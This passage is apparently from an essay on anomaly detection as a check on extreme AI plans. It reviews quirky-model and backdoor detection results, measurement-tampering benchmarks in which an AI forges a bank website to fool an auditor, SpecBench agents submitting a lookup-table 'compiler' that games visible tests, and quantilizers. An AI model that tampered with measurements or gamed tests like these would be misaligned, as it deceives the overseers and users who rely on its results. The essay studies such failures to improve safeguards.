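| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Hemisphere of a city | 80.4% | 95.2% | 52.4%* | 58.3%* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 73.6% | 95.7% | 52.9%* | 55.8%* |
| Sentiment | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 52.4% | 64.2% | 41.5%* | 57.2%* |

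The detectors did very well on arithmetic with both models. On the other tasks, the results ranged from excellent to worse than chance. As with the Polynomaly detectors, a real user could not tell in advance which detector would work best, so the "best" columns overstate how well the method would work in practice. The choice of layer raises the same problem. On sentiment questions with Llama, one attribution detector scored 32% when the researchers combined all layers and 81% at layer 31.

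Averaged over tasks, the best online detector reached an AUROC of 85% for Mistral and 76% for Llama. Quantum entropy, which could use the test batch, reached 94% and 79%. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 85% and a 5% false alarm rate would miss more than half of the anomalies.

The gap between the two models is less clear than these averages suggest. Llama's 76% includes three tasks on which it never learned Bob's behaviour, so there was nothing to detect. Without them, the same detector averages 84%, about as high as Mistral's, though five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. The population questions are stronger evidence of a gap. Both models learned the quirk there, but the detectors averaged 91% with Mistral and were no better than chance with Llama. Even quantum entropy scored only 54% with Llama, compared with 100%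 with Mistral.

SciQ shows how an ordinary change in the data can interfere with detection. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and over 99% of the hard ones "false". A detector that had learned "normal" from the easy questions could be expected to flag every hard one as anomalous, whoever answered it. But the population questions had an equally severe shift, and detection still worked with Mistral, so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

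The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 83% where they agreed and 79% where they disagreed. This is encouraging because a check on the answers alone could not have done that. But the detectors may have been detecting the kind of name in the prompt rather than the way the model reached its answer. Fine-tuning covered all 32 names, so a model that learned the quirk also had to learn which group each name belonged to.

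The results on modular addition support this suspicion. Mistral barely changed its answers for Bob-like names on that task, yet the detectors separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 88%. For a detector meant to find changes in reasoning, those flags look like false alarms. Detectors on deployed systems could raise similar false alarms, since a model may well represent the difference between two customers or two file systems without treating them differently in any way that matters.

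Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think the methods may already help where stakes are low, for instance by filtering out some bad training examples, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and better tests. This seems right, and better tests are at least as urgent as better detectors, because a developer who found excellent detection on addition would have had no warning of the failure on city populations.

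### Why simple baselines were hard to beat

Attribution patching was meant to be the mechanistic part of the project, but EleutherAI reported that none of its methods built on it consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations. In its tests on Mistral, the best average online score was 87%, from the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone, which doesn't explain why the model answered as it did. Adding attribution features lowered the average to 85%.

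Attribution did help in some cases. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 51% on activations and 96% on attribution features. Johnston and colleagues found several cases where activations were useless and attribution worked at least modestly, and far fewer where the reverse was true. However, it is hard to tell beforehand which of the two will work.

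Most of the other differences between detectors were superficial. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new sparse-autoencoder features, so running all three would add little information. Its correlation with an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60. The classifier for misconceptions averaged 64%, and rephrasing the questions was no better than guessing. The misconception method came from work on models that deliberately deceive, where a similar classifier had done much better. Bob only follows a bad rule, which may look quite different inside a model from deliberate deception.

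EleutherAI looked for a reason why detection failed on Llama, and found that the distance between Alice and Bob in the activations predicted the detectors' success very well. The measure of separation is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice and Bob, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. In Johnston and colleagues' data, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Computing S takes labelled examples of Bob, so nobody could use it to find out in advance whether a detector will work on an unknown anomaly.

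EleutherAI found only a weak relationship between the size of a change in a model's behaviour and the size of the change in its activations. Separation in the model's outputs accounted for about 9% of the variation in separation in its activations. Llama was less confident than Mistral when it answered as Bob, which explains some of the failures, but it still clearly followed Bob's rule on population and sentiment questions. EleutherAI concluded that models can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that its methods would not reliably detect.

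Sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows had seemed the most promising remedies, because a better description of the activations might separate the two ways of answering. On Llama, both averaged 74% at best, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI then lowered the work's priority and said it might return to it with a substantially new approach.

The models may have had a distinct mechanism for Bob despite these failures. In an earlier experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts and measured the effect on the answer. In Mistral, one connection between two late processing blocks appeared to play a large part in the switch between Alice and Bob on several tasks. The researchers could find it because they knew which prompts were Bob's. The attribution detectors that examined only attention heads could not have found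 it because it didn't run through any. Balachandran found a similar problem in document detectors, where the signal was present but could not be identified from the normal data.

### Backdoors and tampered measurements

Quirky models are one of several proposed tests. A list of research directions written mostly by Erik Jenner also proposes backdoor detection, in which the detector must decide whether a particular input has set off a model's hidden trigger. This is considerably easier than the better-known problem of reconstructing an unknown trigger from the model alone, because the detector can inspect the suspicious input. It is also enough for a check before execution, which only has to judge the plan in question.

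*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces tests for a different problem, in which an AI makes several measurements show a good outcome that has not happened. Each example has a text, a few yes-or-no measurements and a hidden truth. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set is larger and harder. It includes real positives, where the measurements and the truth are all good, and fake positives, where only the measurements are good. The researchers took a model that predicts the measurements and tried to make it separate real positives from fake ones without labels for the untrusted set.

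The simplest of the four datasets consists of short Python programs based on ARC's vault. A protector and a robber act on a list that contains a diamond, and three commands then report the shine, the hardness and the printed contents of the list. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness passes the hardness measurement and altered functions falsify the other two. The second dataset is much closer to plan review. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI describes its plan to reach a profit target. GPT-4 then predicted what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call to the bank and the transaction records. In one story, the AI decides to forge the website and trick the auditor into using it.

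The questions in the other two datasets were whether a text met a condition that triggers certain edits, and whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests.

The most successful method used cases where tampering had only partly worked. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something odd has probably happened. The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then used it to look for similar signs in cases where all the measurements agreed. Another method, dirtiness probing, trained a classifier to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, guessing that it would be most confident about the fakes.

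Both methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, the stories and the edited texts. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a classifier trained on the true labels for the diamond programs and the stories. On the edited texts, they fell clearly short of it. None of the new methods improved on the baselines for program correctness, perhaps because the models were poor at predicting the test results. Some baselines did worse than chance on the stories, so what they had learned from the trusted stories tended to give wrong answers on the harder ones.

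Roger and colleagues suspect that the last two datasets were hard partly because failed tampering left no strong evidence in them. This is worrying because a capable planner that tampers only when it expects to succeed would leave few failed attempts to learn from, and its first successful attempt may be the one that does serious harm. The method also needs several separate measurements of the same outcome, and many tasks have only one.

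### Would this catch an extreme solution?

Researchers gave quirky and backdoored models their second way of answering by repeatedly training them on it. Jenner and his collaborators think this makes backdoor tests a weak stand-in for a scheming model, which would misbehave in a way that nobody had trained. For example, further training on trusted data often removes a backdoor, but a model that was scheming all along would have already gone through that training and kept scheming. They suggest testing detectors on mechanisms that ordinary training produced, and worry that any benchmark with known answers may be a poor guide to realistic cases.

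The mismatch is greater for extreme solutions, because the planner may have no second mechanism. The cauldron agent floods the workplace because that plan scored highest, which is also why it would pour four buckets if nothing scored higher. Its activations while choosing could be normal. The two plans differ in how they lead to a full cauldron, so a detector would have to examine the model that predicts their consequences, as in ARC's proposal. The quirky experiments don't involve such a model.

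The tampering stories are closer to this safeguard, since the detector classifies a plan by whether its apparent success would be real. But the dataset deliberately includes AIs that profit from hacking, identity theft or forgery, and these count as real positives because the money does arrive. A plan that filled a cauldron by flooding the workplace would also pass, because the cauldron really would be full. Even a perfect tampering detector would therefore catch only the extreme solutions that work by falsifying measurements.

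None of the main benchmarks uses inputs that a search process optimized for a high score. A commenter under Jenner's post proposed a test that would. The tester would search for a string of characters that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic problem, then add it to the question 78 + 92. The answer would be correct but would no longer depend on the sum. Jenner's side of the discussion agreed that this ought to count as an anomaly, but noted that it may be hard to tell how much the string contributed to the answer when the answer is right.

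EleutherAI ran one small experiment of this type with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of about 80% in a standard classifier. It did no better than chance in a classifier hardened against such attacks, and an attribution method did only slightly better than chance there. The attack searched for changes that would fool the classifier and did not try to evade the detector.

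## Can a detector tell a dangerous extreme from a harmless new idea?

Detectors that score plans and detectors that score a model's activations both flag departures from the normal, but their users want to prevent harm. How much flagging the unusual helps to prevent harm depends on what makes a plan extreme. A plan can be extreme because it scores much higher on the objective than ordinary plans, because it is rare, or because it has a large effect on the world. Flooding the workplace to fill a cauldron is extreme in all three ways, which makes it easy to treat them as a single property.

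How unusual a plan is often doesn't match how large its effects are. A large company's monthly payroll affects thousands of people but is very ordinary. Taylor and colleagues' tiny screwdriver would be unlike any normal one but change almost nothing, so it is one of the low-impact extremes that Yudkowsky mentioned. A detector built to catch large effects would flag the payroll and miss the screwdriver.

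### When a very high score is a warning

A proxy objective may track what people want only in familiar situations. Let V be a plan's real value and E the error in the proxy, so that the planner's score is V + E. Suppose V runs from 0 to 10 among familiar plans and E stays within 1 point of zero. A familiar plan that scores 9 is then worth at least 8. If the planner finds a plan that scores 40, V or E must be far above its familiar range, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

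If the objective is complete, E is zero everywhere and no score is too high. Yudkowsky likewise says, in listing the premises of his argument, that if people's values were simple enough to write down in full, the top-scoring plan would be what they wanted. But most objectives leave things out. In his example, an agent that made humans as safe as possible would reduce their freedom to zero, because freedom isn't part of the goal. So a high score is alarming to the extent that the objective omits things people care about, and the size of the plan's effects limits the damage the omission can do.

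### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game went against conventional teaching. Just after the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. According to the Barbican Centre, that figure came from AlphaGo's calculations.

AlphaGo studied thousands of expert games to learn how people play, and one of its networks gives each legal move a probability. This probability is effectively an anomaly score, with 1 in 10,000 equal to a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Another network predicts who will win, so the program could rate a move as both improbable and good. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a report on the game, describes move 37 as both. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, credits the move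 with helping to win the game.

Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, and it helped him win. A detector with a threshold of 12 bits would have flagged both excellent moves, and probably some unremarkable ones too. A Go board has 361 points, and if 200 legal moves each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human would play one of them about twice in 100 moves.

If a detector had flagged AlphaGo's move 37, a reviewer would have struggled to clear it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said after the game that his team had not been very confident even near the end, because the professional commentators kept changing their minds.

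Move 37 was harmless for reasons unrelated to its probability. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the objective had no gap to exploit, and the move's effects were limited to the game. If the programmers had rewarded captured stones instead of wins, an equally improbable move might have lost the game. People also want moves like this one. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) treats move 37 as a sign that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. A safeguard that blocked every plan of this kind would remove much of the reason for building a capable planner.

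### Strange code and ordinary code

Programming agents have produced both unusual and ordinary kinds of harmful work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests, and scored the results on hidden tests. One task was to build a compiler that translates C programs into instructions a machine can run. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a "compiler" that only looked up answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Real compilers look nothing like this, so an anomaly detector would have had a good chance of catching it.

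The same detector would probably have left some of the databases unflagged. Agents often wrote separate pieces of code for selecting, joining and grouping records. Each piece worked by itself and passed its own visible test. But the pieces didn't share information about the columns, so a query that joined two tables and then grouped the result could fail. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider it a deliberate exploit, but a business that installed it would have a database that failed on everyday queries.

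These cases and the traffic agents from Pan and colleagues' simulations fill all four combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | AlphaGo's move 37 | The lookup-table compiler; the traffic agents that stopped their cars on the ramp |
| Ordinary | The traffic agents that merged their cars | The database that failed on combined queries |

The harms here are mild because they happened in tests and simulations. But a safeguard has to separate dangerous plans from harmless ones, and an anomaly score only sorts plans by how unusual they are.

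People who defend computer networks have met the same difficulty and call it the semantic gap. An intrusion detector can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag the rest, but most unusual traffic is not an attack. It may come from new software, a badly configured machine or a sudden rush of visitors. The operator needs to know whether someone is breaking in, but the flag shows only that the traffic is unusual. In 2010, despite extensive academic research, organizations still used machine learning much less than other methods to detect intrusions in live networks. That record is discouraging for plan detection, because network defenders have far more data on normal traffic than anyone has on normal plans.

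A rare plan with a very high score deserves more suspicion than a rare packet of network traffic, because a planner picks its plan for the score and proxies tend to fail at extremes. But rarity and a high score still don't distinguish exploits from discoveries, as the two groups of Riverraid agents showed.

### A defence that nobody has tried before

Checking the reasons behind a plan doesn't automatically distinguish a dangerous plan from a harmless new one. Suppose the trusted data for ARC's vault contains no attempted robberies. "Nobody tried to steal the diamond" then counts as a plausibly good explanation of that data. This explanation covers neither a clever defence nor tampering with the sensors, so ARC's algorithm can give both the lowest possible score. Christiano wrote that the detection "may work too well", because it flags a creative solution just as it flags a hacked camera.

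He considered this much more serious than false alarms from harmless but uncommon reasons. Developers can reduce those false alarms by lowering ε. But if the data contains no robberies, a new defence may be as improbable as tampering, and then no value of ε separates them.

Christiano still thought the method could be useful. A planner limited to familiar mechanisms could outperform people, and its plans could even be too complicated for anyone to understand, as long as the diamond stayed on camera for the normal reason. If the aim is only to catch a model that turns on its developers, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar case and have people review it. Neither point helps an owner who needs the AI to stop a new kind of robber.

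### Two sensors and their common cause

ARC saw no way to fix the problem using only one sensor. "The normal reason for this reading" could refer to the diamond being safe, but it could equally refer to an earlier cause, such as nobody having come to the vault. A second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, helps to identify the right cause.

When no one tries to steal the diamond, the camera shows it because light reflects off it, and the plate shows the correct weight because the diamond rests on it. The nearest cause these two readings share is that the diamond is in its place. A clever defence acts before that shared cause by keeping the diamond in place, and both readings then follow as usual. A robber who loops the video and puts a weight on the plate bypasses the shared cause and produces each reading separately.

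ARC's proposed algorithm uses this difference as follows:

1. Take the fact that both sensors tend to look normal together on the trusted data, and find every partial explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of it.
2. For the new case, keep only the partial explanations that also account for the camera reading by itself and the plate reading by itself.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the sensors. If it accounts for very little, flag the plan.

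The second step is the addition to the basic algorithm. To see why it helps, suppose that the owner wears the diamond on 10% of trusted nights, when both sensors show it missing. Let S be 1 when the diamond is in place and R be 1 when a robber has faked both readings. If S and R are independent and each reading is roughly S + R, then

Cov(camera, plate) = Var(S) + Var(R).

Var(S) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If tampering has a probability of 0.00005 under the explanation, Var(R) is also about 0.00005, or 0.06% of the total. With ε = 0.001, a partial explanation can omit Var(R) but must keep Var(S).

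Suppose a new defence stops a robber. To account for either sensor's reading, a partial explanation must include the fact that the defence kept the diamond in place. It must already include Var(S), the link by which a diamond in place makes both sensors look normal together. Every explanation that remains after the second step therefore accounts for the sensors' agreement, and the plan passes.

In the tampering case, a partial explanation can include "the robber faked the camera" and "the robber faked the plate" but leave out Var(R), which connects them because the robber caused both fakes. This explanation accounts for each reading but treats their agreement as a coincidence, so the detector flags the plan. The method works only because tampering contributes so little to the agreement between the readings in the trusted data that an explanation can leave out Var(R).

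This remedy needs everything the basic algorithm needs, including a usable definition of an explanation and trusted data with almost no tampering. It also assumes that explanations break into separate links, so that one can keep a cause of each reading and drop the connection between them. ARC thought this plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation.

The choice of sensors also matters. If both readings pass through one computer before anyone sees them, the computer's record is their nearest shared cause, even on normal nights. A robber who altered the record would produce both readings through that same cause, so the tampering could go undetected. A single fake with the right appearance and weight might cause similar trouble, since one object would account for both readings.

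ARC suggested toy worlds for testing mechanistic anomaly detection, one of which has suitable sensors for the two-sensor method. It is a grid where a robot can push rocks and a diamond around, two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a plate reports weight. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. In the deception ARC describes, objects of the right colour go in front of the cameras and one of the right weight goes on the plate. This is the easier case, in which each kind of sensor has a separate fake. In 2022, ARC reported no test of the two-sensor method and had mostly set the method aside until it had a better account of explanations. The methods that Roger and colleagues tried on tampered measurements also use several sensors, but they don't implement the two-sensor method.

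Even a perfect version of this remedy would approve the flooded-workplace plan, as would a perfect tampering detector. The remedy lets a planner reach a real result by new means, including terrible ones.

### Holding back part of the goal

Another approach is to check a plan against other things its user wants. Gillen (2025), in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, compares extreme solutions with overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data in an odd way that fails on new data. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it.) Developers detect overfitting by testing the model on data they kept out of training. This works because they have more data than they need to find a good model.

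A goal such as "bring me some coffee" is too short to divide in this way, so Gillen first makes it longer than necessary. The user describes the desired outcome, the kind of plan that should lead to it and the consequences it should have, at several levels of detail. The planner receives one part of this description, g, and the designers hold back the rest, q. The planner searches for a plan p that achieves g according to its world model, the part of the system that predicts consequences. The same world model then predicts whether p also satisfies q. If it does, that is good evidence in favour of p, because the planner did not choose p to satisfy q.

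For the coffee, g says that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The held-back conditions are:

- energy, water and gas use stay within normal bounds;
- nobody in the house hears loud noises;
- the number of people in the house stays the same;
- the number of visitors expected over the next week doesn't change;
- electromagnetic radiation stays roughly normal;
- everyone nearby spends roughly as much money as before;
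- no information that someone could act on leaves the building;
- the plan uses the kettle in the kitchen;
- the plan uses the coffee grounds in the cupboard.

Suppose the planner plans to order from 20 cafés at once in case some are late. This makes it more likely that coffee arrives, much as extra subagents make a full cauldron more likely. The plan fails the conditions on money and visitors, without anyone having had to anticipate it.

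Gillen's harder example is copying a strawberry exactly, down to its cells. The goal has nine parts, and he withholds three from the planner: the number, type and position of the cells; a ban on self-copying nanomachines; and no effects on quantities outside the room, such as the world population. One of the six parts the planner receives measures how normal the plan looks, so unusualness is only one consideration among many in this design.

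The scheme's conditions need careful writing, and someone has to translate them into terms the world model uses, a difficulty Gillen sets aside. If designers revise the goal each time a plan fails, until one passes, they are in effect training on the held-back part. The scheme also fails if the planner knows about the check and looks for ways around it.

### Do clever ideas and exploits really differ?

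A commenter under Gillen's post objected that there is no principled distinction between a clever solution and an exploited loophole, because people choose the label according to whether they like the result. The commenter concluded that any system that reliably blocks exploits must also block clever solutions, which is a drawback, though perhaps one worth accepting. Gillen replied that the two differ in structure, because an exploit takes advantage of a difference between the written goal and the real one. Information about the real goal can reveal this. He argued that the check has no drawback if the held-back conditions include only things that people truly want.

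Move 37 counts against the commenter's first claim. It would have been a good move even if everyone watching had hated it, because the rules determine who wins. The lookup-table compiler was a bad compiler before anyone looked at it, because it could not translate a new program and the specification required it to. In both cases, whether the plan served the real goal didn't depend on anyone's reaction.

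But this works best when the real goal is settled beforehand. People disagree about the political harm that made the early pandemic restrictions count as an exploit, and some may not know their own view until they see a plan and its results. The commenter's description seems accurate for cases like this, because there is no fixed goal to measure the gap against.

The commenter then refined the objection, arguing that a condition based on how people expect the solution to look will rule out clever solutions, because those are unexpected. A condition that only restates something people want does no harm. Holding back some of these restatements is better still, as long as a failure leads an institution to investigate how it wrote the goal. Gillen agreed that his post contained some conditions of the first kind, perhaps too many, but pointed out that people can also want what they expect. For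 example, he both expects and wants coffee-making to be quiet.

His own list shows how easily a detector could mistake a harmless new idea for a dangerous extreme. Accepting a cup from a neighbour who has just made a fresh pot would get the user hot coffee sooner and with less effort. At least two of the nine conditions, those on the kettle and the cupboard, would flag this plan, though no reasonable user would mind it. The limits on noise, spending and leaked information look much more like things the user really wants.

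Another exchange under the post concerns Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, playing Minecraft. When someone asked it to collect wood, it took the wood from a person's house. One participant suspected that the model had not perceived the situation well enough. Another thought that an explicit instruction not to break the house would have prevented it. Breaking wooden blocks is ordinary in Minecraft, so the individual steps would not look strange. A held-back condition that the house must still be standing would catch the plan under either explanation. In a second example, a user asked Claude for protection, and it built walls around the player whenever monsters were near. This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which humans are safe but not free, and "the player can still move" would be a suitable held-back condition.

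### Tests of held-back conditions

*SpecBench* is close to a working model of Gillen's scheme. The agent works toward visible tests of individual features, and the hidden tests combine those features without adding requirements beyond the specification. In the run that produced the lookup-table compiler, the agent had earlier written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it for the table because the table passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed 0% of the hidden ones.

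The hidden tests also caught the faulty database, which an anomaly detector would have classed as ordinary. But they can't show whether an agent exploited the visible tests or just wrote poor code. Zhao and colleagues call every gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, though they found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. A safeguard may not need to distinguish the two, since a user has reason to reject the program either way. But the results are weaker evidence that held-back conditions can find exploits specifically.

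Moving some of the hidden requirements into the visible tests had mixed effects. On the database task, adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9, but on the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. A planner given a more complete goal may therefore still fail the requirements that remain hidden, sometimes by a wider margin.

Gillen's claim that the check has no downside depends on whether anyone can write conditions that contain only what people want. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents on a similar problem in *SpecGuardBench*. In each of 291 tasks, an agent received one written requirement and a program that met it, then wrote checks for that requirement. The checks had to reject a program that violated the requirement and accept the original program and harmless variations of it. The violations were subtle enough that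 the software's existing tests missed them.

| Agent | Caught the violation | Rejected a valid program | Made no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

The false alarms came from checks that demanded more than the requirement did, often because they copied details of the example program. As the commenter feared, the agents wrote down how they expected a solution to look. In a further test on 100 tasks, Zhong and colleagues used a faulty program as the example without saying so. The checks then rejected the correct program on 12–41% of tasks, depending on the agent, compared with 0–15% before. The agents had treated the faulty example as the standard, even though they were instructed to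 follow the written requirement.

These rates probably understate the difficulty for really new ideas. The valid variations differed from the original program only in code that the requirement did not restrict, so none of them was a bold new design. Careful people might write better conditions than these agents did. But each task had a clear written requirement, which few everyday goals have.

Gillen therefore seems right that exploits and clever solutions can differ in structure, but it seems a check will still usually block some clever solutions, as the commenter argues. How many it blocks depends on how well its designers separate what they want from what they expect.

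### What a detector needs besides rarity

Several of Gillen's conditions are anomaly checks that require energy use, radiation and spending to stay near their normal values. They work better than a general anomaly score because somebody has chosen which variables should stay normal and left the planner free to change others. Similarly, a Go program may create positions that nobody has seen, as long as it doesn't interfere with the opponent or the electricity supply. A detector needs to know which features are allowed to be novel. It can't get this from the reference set, because a record of what usually happens doesn't show which features people care about.

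The detector also needs to predict how the plan will affect the protected features. An engineer could have required that no driver wait more than ten minutes, even without foreseeing that the traffic agents would block a ramp. But checking that requirement takes a simulator that tracks individual waiting times as well as average speed. The prediction also has to cover what will really happen, not just what the sensors will show. A method like ARC's would help with this if it worked.

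No list of protected features will be complete. A complete list would amount to what Yudkowsky calls full coverage, and designers who had one could give it to the planner as its goal. A general anomaly score can still help with unlisted features by flagging plans with unusual predicted consequences for review. Somebody then has to decide whether those consequences are bad, and no measurement of the plan can settle that when people weigh the downsides differently.

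## Does detection survive a planner that searches hard?

A detector with a low error rate can fail when a planner considers many candidates, even if the planner makes no attempt to deceive it. Suppose 1 candidate plan in 100 is dangerous and the detector misses 1% of the dangerous ones. Then 1 candidate in 10,000 is both dangerous and unflagged. Suppose also that dangerous plans score higher on the proxy objective than any safe plan, as flooding the workplace did. A planner that picks the best unflagged plan will then pick a dangerous one whenever the detector misses at least one among its N candidates, which happens with probability

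1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen plan is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If the detector's miss rate falls to a tenth, the planner can search only ten times as many candidates at the same risk. Keeping the risk near 1% in this example requires a miss rate of about 1/N for N candidates, so a planner that considers a million candidates needs a detector that misses only about one dangerous plan in a million.

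The calculation assumes that the planner draws its candidates independently from one source, that every dangerous plan has the same chance of passing the detector, and that dangerous plans always outscore safe ones. If danger were unrelated to score, the chosen plan would be dangerous about once in 10,000 choices, however long the planner searched. If only a tenth of the dangerous plans outscored every safe one, 10,000 candidates would give a risk of about 10% instead of 63%. Misses probably also cluster in practice, because a detector that misses one way of copying a customer's card number will tend to miss its variants. The risk is then lower than the table suggests if the planner never reaches such a cluster, but if it does, a dangerous plan will almost certainly pass the detector.

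The 63% risk also depends on the planner moving on to the next-best plan after each flag, which is how it arrives at a nearest unblocked strategy. If the detector checked only the top-scoring plan, and the planner stopped if that plan was flagged, the risk could never exceed the 1% miss rate.

A milder version of this problem arises in programming when a language model keeps writing solutions until one passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used larger sets of hidden tests to measure how often the passing solutions were wrong. More attempts don't make a passing solution more likely to be correct, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing can't raise. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized each wrong solution that passed, the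 best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. The problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues add that models trained against an imperfect check may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of doing the task well.

Running the detector several times on each plan helps only if its errors vary from one run to the next. Let p be the share of good candidates, T the chance that a check accepts a good one and F the chance that it accepts a bad one. The share of accepted candidates that are good is then

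pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which repeating the check makes this worse. The check accepts 90% of the good answers every time. Of the bad answers, 60% pass three times out of four, and the other 40% pass one time in twenty. A single check therefore accepts 47% of the bad answers, and if 40% of all answers are good (p = 0.4), 56% of accepted answers are good. A majority vote over many checks accepts all of the 60% of bad answers that usually pass, and the share of accepted answers that are good falls to 50%.

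### Selecting less strongly

Designers can also limit how strongly the planner selects. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares plans to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A person who picks at random will almost certainly get a good one, but a planner that optimizes as hard as it can might choose only among bad apples.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, puts this idea into a formal rule. It starts from a trusted distribution T over actions, for example the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks at random from what remains. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so for any measure of harm c that is never negative,

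Σₐ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ T(a)c(a),

where P is the quantilizer's own distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. Nobody has to know what c is.

In the earlier example, the trusted distribution can be the mix of candidates that the detector leaves unflagged. About 1 in 10,000 of these is dangerous, but the dangerous plans score highest, so they make up about 1 in 100 of the top 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore picks a dangerous plan about 1% of the time, no matter how many candidates it examines. Taking the best of 100 random candidates also picks a dangerous plan at most about 1% of the time, because one has to appear among the 100 before the planner can pick it. The planner in the table becomes dangerous because it increases the number of candidates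 from 100 to 10,000 and beyond.

No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The guarantee must hold even if c is zero for every action except one, so the rule can't raise any action's probability above T(a)/q. A quantilizer gives the best actions exactly that probability. According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizers also give the best guaranteed lower bound on true value when what the objective leaves out can only make things worse.

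A threshold on surprisal gives much weaker protection. A threshold of b bits removes plans whose probability under the trusted distribution is below 2⁻ᵇ, but the planner can pick any remaining plan with certainty, which can multiply that plan's probability by up to 2ᵇ. The 11-bit threshold that separated Plan A from Plan B allows a factor of 2,048. Ordinary plans of 100 steps, with 1 bit of surprisal per step, need a threshold above 100 bits. A threshold that high could let expected harm rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so it gives no useful bound.

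To keep its guarantee, a quantilizer must also give up good plans. If people would play AlphaGo's move 37 once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer that picked from the top 1% of human play would choose it at most once in 100 times, even if it ranked the move first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts planning everywhere and so greatly reduces performance.

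Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Picking from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular harmful sequence about a million times more likely, because the factors of 2 multiply. Picking a whole 20-step plan from the top half would at most double that sequence's probability, but agents often can't write the whole plan in advance. If ordinary actions have very good or very bad effects that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer may also multiply the harm without keeping the benefits that offset it. If the proxy is so poor that every plan in the top 1% is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always pick a harmful plan without breaking its guarantee.

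A planner that only needs a good enough result, like the cauldron agent, can get it by building a subagent that maximizes. Quantilizers may avoid this problem. MIRI points out that a quantilizer usually won't delegate in this way if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

### Loopholes in what counts as conservative

On Arbital, Yudkowsky warns that even a simple and narrow concept of a conservative plan may include a few dangerous cases, and a powerful search for the highest-scoring conservative plan could find them. Suppose a planner has learned its concept of a burrito from five good ones and looks for the burrito that keeps longest. It considers 10,000 recipes that use shop ingredients and normal cooking. Almost all the burritos keep for a few days, but one keeps for a year, perhaps because it contains something that kills whatever eats it.

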